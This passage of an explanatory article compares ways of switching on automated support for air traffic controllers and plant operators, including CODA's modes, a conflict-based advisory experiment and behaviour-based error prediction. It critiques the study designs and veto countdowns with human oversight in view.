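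Most workload triggers also respond only after the workload has risen, as IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*. The help then arrives when the operator has the least time to read it.

### Switching support on and off

CODA, an assistant for controllers who handle aircraft between airports, uses a measurement to trigger support. It comes from a European project with nine partners, including the Dutch aerospace centre NLR (Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, 2025, *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*). *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The assistant may help with routine tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, but the controller remains responsible for keeping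 aircraft apart.

CODA has three modes. In manual mode it only monitors and informs. In "proactive-light" mode it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In "proactive-strong" mode it announces that it is taking over a task, and the controller has a short time to veto it.

The software rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future. For each of the three it calculates

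S = w₁ × current level + w₂ × predicted level

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The highest of the three scores determines the mode.

Veyrié and colleagues give no calibrated values, so suppose the weights are equal and CODA starts recommending at a score of 2.25 and stops at 1.75. If traffic is medium now and the software predicts that it will be high, the score is 2.5 and recommendations begin. If the prediction falls back to medium, the score is 2 and they continue. They stop only when the prediction falls to low, which lowers the score to 1.5. With a single threshold of 2.25, support would go on and off each time the prediction wavered between medium and high. CODA also changes mode only after the score has stayed past a threshold for a minimum time.

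CODA stays in proactive-strong mode only while it has a reliable reading of the controller's mental state. This prevents the software from taking over tasks based on bad data. But if a sensor came loose during a traffic peak, the controller would have to start approving each task again.

### Advice after decisions that create conflicts

IJtsma and colleagues wanted a trigger that acts before workload rises. They cite a study in which about half of controllers' responses to short-term conflict alerts created further conflicts and alerts, so a decision that creates a conflict is a sign of more work to come.

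In the simulation, participants kept aircraft apart by changing their headings. After each change, the software calculated how many conflicts it had added, meaning pairs of aircraft due to lose the required separation within about five minutes. It did the same for four alternatives, turning either of the two aircraft left or right. If the participant's turn added more conflicts than the best alternative, the software recorded a "self-complicating" decision. A turn that added two conflicts would count if another option added only one, but not if every option added two.

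Support came on after one, two or three such decisions, depending on the threshold being tested. A sound and a bar on the screen announced it, and the display highlighted the aircraft in the new conflict. A pop-up window then listed advisories, each with a proposed turn for one aircraft and a 15-second countdown. Participants could accept or reject an advisory, and if they did neither, the software carried out the turn. Support ended after 30 seconds, but any advisory still on the screen stayed until the participant answered it or its countdown ended.

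The participants were 18 students and staff from a Dutch aerospace faculty. None was a working controller, but all had used the same simulator in earlier experiments. After eight training runs, each participant did one 15-minute run at each threshold and one without support, in varied order. The traffic was the same each time, with about 11 aircraft at once and nine built-in conflicts. IJtsma and colleagues excluded two participants who performed much worse than the rest. This made the data cleaner but removed people who might have needed the support most.

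| Measure | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Time with support on | 24% at a threshold of one, less at two and three | Yes |
| Conflicts that participants created | Fewer at lower thresholds, about eight per run at a threshold of one | Yes, for one against three or no support, and two against no support |
| Short-term conflict alerts | Fewest at a threshold of one | Yes |
| Turns carried out | Fewer at a threshold of one than at three or without support | Yes |
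| Turns plus clicks on advisories | Roughly constant | No |
| Rated workload | No clear change | No |
| Effort and frustration | Higher at thresholds of one and two | No test reported |
| Rated acceptance of the system | Slightly lower at lower thresholds | No |

Participants accepted about 85% of the advisories. That share fell slightly at lower thresholds, but the fall was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that frequent support makes people less willing to accept it. The rise in frustration is more believable because it fits what participants said afterwards.

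The workload ratings hardly changed, which makes sense because the advisories saved participants some turns, but participants had to read and answer them. Ratings of mental demand fell slightly at the lower thresholds, while ratings of effort and frustration rose.

Self-made conflicts did fall, but the design made this likely because the software used the number of new conflicts to trigger support and choose its advice, and the researchers used much the same number to judge the result. The fall in conflict alerts is better evidence of a benefit. Aircraft came too close to each other only once in the experiment, after a participant at the lowest threshold had rejected an advisory, so the experiment can't show whether support prevents such events.

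IJtsma and colleagues blame rejected advice for most of the conflicts that remained at the lowest threshold, because a fully automated run created only three. This is doubtful because each period of support was triggered by a decision that had already created a conflict, before there was any advice to reject. Support was active for 24% of the 15-minute run, which is about seven 30-second periods if the run and the periods used the same clock.

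### Plans the software knew nothing about

Participants' main complaint was that the advice interfered with their own plans. They often deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one of them again later, but the software evaluated every turn as if it were final.

Suppose a controller turns aircraft A away from B, which puts A in conflict with C four minutes later. The controller intends to turn A back in one minute. The trigger classifies the first turn as a mistake, and the advisory proposes another solution. The controller then has 15 seconds to evaluate that solution and rethink any later steps that depended on the original plan.

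The advisories already had some strategic conformance because they followed common controller practice, such as turning the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. That does not help much when the disagreement is about a sequence of turns. IJtsma and colleagues expect more frustration among professionals, because their plans are probably more elaborate. Professionals may also create fewer conflicts by accident, which would make a larger share of the interventions they receive mistaken.

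One remedy is for the software to wait until the conflict with C is two minutes away. By then the controller would normally have made the second turn, leaving nothing to correct, but whenever the conflict really was a mistake, the controller would lose two minutes of lead time. Another option is to highlight the new conflict without proposing a solution. IJtsma and colleagues favour this because it depends less on guessing what the controller intends. Other researchers are trying to infer intentions directly, and CORDIS's *Deciphering Intents of Air traffic controllers, workLOad assessment and Gaze analysis* lists a European project on the subject.

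Grid software could have an easier task because operators usually prepare planned switching in advance. In the overload scenario, taking a line out of service might raise the load on another line for a few minutes between two steps. A trigger with access to the switching plan could ignore that rise and respond only if the load stayed high after the next step.

### What should happen when a countdown ends

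In IJtsma and colleagues' experiment, an unanswered advisory had the same effect on the traffic as an accepted one. Logs should still record expired advice separately from accepted advice, because a lack of response doesn't show that the operator agreed.

| When time runs out | Where it could work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The software carries out the action | The action is easy to reverse and delay is dangerous | The operator never saw the advice |
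| The advice disappears | The action is no longer useful | The operator loses the warning along with the remedy |
| The advice stays, marked as out of date | The operator may still learn something from it | Old messages build up |
| The advice goes to a colleague | Someone else is free | Both people act, or neither does |

A 15-second countdown would be far too short in the overload scenario, where the operator needs about half a minute just to look up from the switching job. If the software then reconnected lines at the substation on its own, it could endanger a crew working there. An operator's failure to respond should never count as approval when a wrong action could injure someone.

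The countdown should instead show how long the remedy remains available. At 14:05, when it becomes too late to start redispatch, the software should remove that suggestion, keep the warning about the line on the screen, and show reconnection with its own deadline.

CODA's proactive-strong mode relies on a veto, so the length of the countdown matters a great deal. An early version allowed 5 seconds. Two experienced controllers who reviewed the final prototype told Veyrié and colleagues that this was much too short. They preferred 10 seconds, and 15 even more. They also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time until CODA had started it, which is a sensible rule for a countdown of any length.

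Nobody has shown that 15 seconds is enough. As an invented example, suppose CODA takes over 100 tasks and should have left 10 of them alone. If controllers have time to check half of the tasks and notice 80% of the mistakes in those, they stop four of the 10. If a longer countdown lets them check 90% of the tasks, they stop about seven. Researchers should therefore measure how often controllers check a task before time runs out, as well as how often they use the veto.

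### Prompts at fixed intervals

A clock-based trigger needs no sensors or model of the operator. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, simulated one person supervising several unmanned vehicles and tested three rates at which the scheduler prompted the operator to consider a new plan. Rapid replanning raised workload and worsened overall performance.

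Operators who ignored the scheduler's prompts, or replanned more often than prompted, had a higher workload, and their vehicles accomplished less. This doesn't prove that following the prompts would have helped, because the researchers did not decide who did so. Some operators may have ignored the prompts because they were already falling behind.

Studies of a simpler task had a partly different result. According to IJtsma and colleagues, when researchers switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control at fixed intervals, more frequent switching improved performance but raised workload ratings. Frequent prompts may have done more harm in replanning for several vehicles because replanning takes more thought than handing over a tracking task. A scheduler could reduce the burden by checking for a better plan at fixed intervals but prompting the operator only when the improvement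 is worth the interruption.

### Predicting a wrong response to an alarm

Plant control systems already record much of what operators do, so a trigger based on behaviour might need no wearable sensors. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) explored this with data from 87 of the 92 volunteers who ran the simulated formaldehyde plant. They measured how fast the volunteers responded, how many alarms they silenced or acknowledged, and how many plant displays and procedures they opened.

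Amazu and colleagues first used a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measures of behaviour and converts the total into a probability of error. They added and removed measures step by step, keeping those that improved the prediction. They then used a Bayesian network, which represents how the measures depend on one another and can still give an estimate when some are missing. They found several measures that helped predict error and suggest using them to give operators timely support.

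The researchers analysed recorded data and did not use the predictions to switch support on during the experiment. A live version would be harder to build. They measured response times from the moment they introduced the fault, but the software in a real plant may not be able to detect when a fault began. They also counted alarms and displays over the whole scenario, so those totals were complete only at the end, too late to help.

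The same behaviour can also mean different things. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign that someone has not recognised the critical one. Yet in the hardest scenario, participants whose alarms had priority colours acknowledged more alarms and made fewer errors than those with plain white ones. A model trained on one alarm display might therefore misjudge operators who use another.

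Even a fairly accurate trigger can be wrong in most of its activations. Amazu and colleagues cite an earlier study of control-room operators that classified workload from speech and system logs, with an average accuracy of 72% when trained on a single operator. Suppose a trigger detected 72% of overloaded minutes, wrongly came on in 28% of the others, and operators were overloaded one minute in ten. Only about 22% of its activations would then be justified, because overload is rare enough that false activations would outnumber correct ones.

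Support also has to work under the conditions that trigger it. In the two easier scenarios, participants with AI suggestions reacted and recovered faster than those with only on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, which included an alarm flood, the participants with AI suggestions acknowledged more alarms, but no other measure differed significantly. With about 21 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, a workload trigger would have turned on this AI in the scenario with the least evidence that it helped.

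### Trying CODA with controllers

Veyrié and colleagues developed CODA's screen in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight controllers took part, each an instructor with more than 15 years' experience, along with some students. The controllers wanted five or six minutes' notice of a change of mode and found three minutes uncomfortable. They preferred a plain fatigue warning, with details available on request, to a continuous display of their mental state. They warned that they would not use an assistant they had to keep checking. These requirements are useful, but the workshops did not measure whether the design improved performance.

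The project then ran CODA in a live simulation with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to having to monitor the aircraft the AI was handling. The advisories in IJtsma and colleagues' experiment also replaced some of the work with supervision.

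CODA's news summary nevertheless reports that workload improved in the tests. The summary also covers earlier exercises, which may explain the difference, but it should not outweigh Bonelli's more specific result. The simulation had only four controllers, too few to settle whether workload improved.

CODA has been tested live as a complete system. Bonelli reports that EEG reliably assessed the controllers' current mental states, and that predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate than those of workload and fatigue. The results do not show whether live EEG readings triggered the switching, or whether traffic and task load alone would have worked as well, without controllers having to wear electrodes for a whole shift.

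*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO*, published in 2026, leaves this open. It found that an index combining several EEG measures rose and fell with performance in 17 professional controllers. But their software tools changed on a fixed timetable, regardless of the EEG readings, with eight minutes each of extensive automation, ordinary tools and faulty automation. CODA's list of news and events records the end of the project's technical work but no later trial.

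In June 2026, Veyrié and colleagues still listed a comparison between CODA's adaptive modes and a fixed mode as future work. Such a trial could also include a version triggered by traffic and task load alone, tested with the same controllers and traffic. If that version did as well as the one with EEG, the EEG would be unnecessary.
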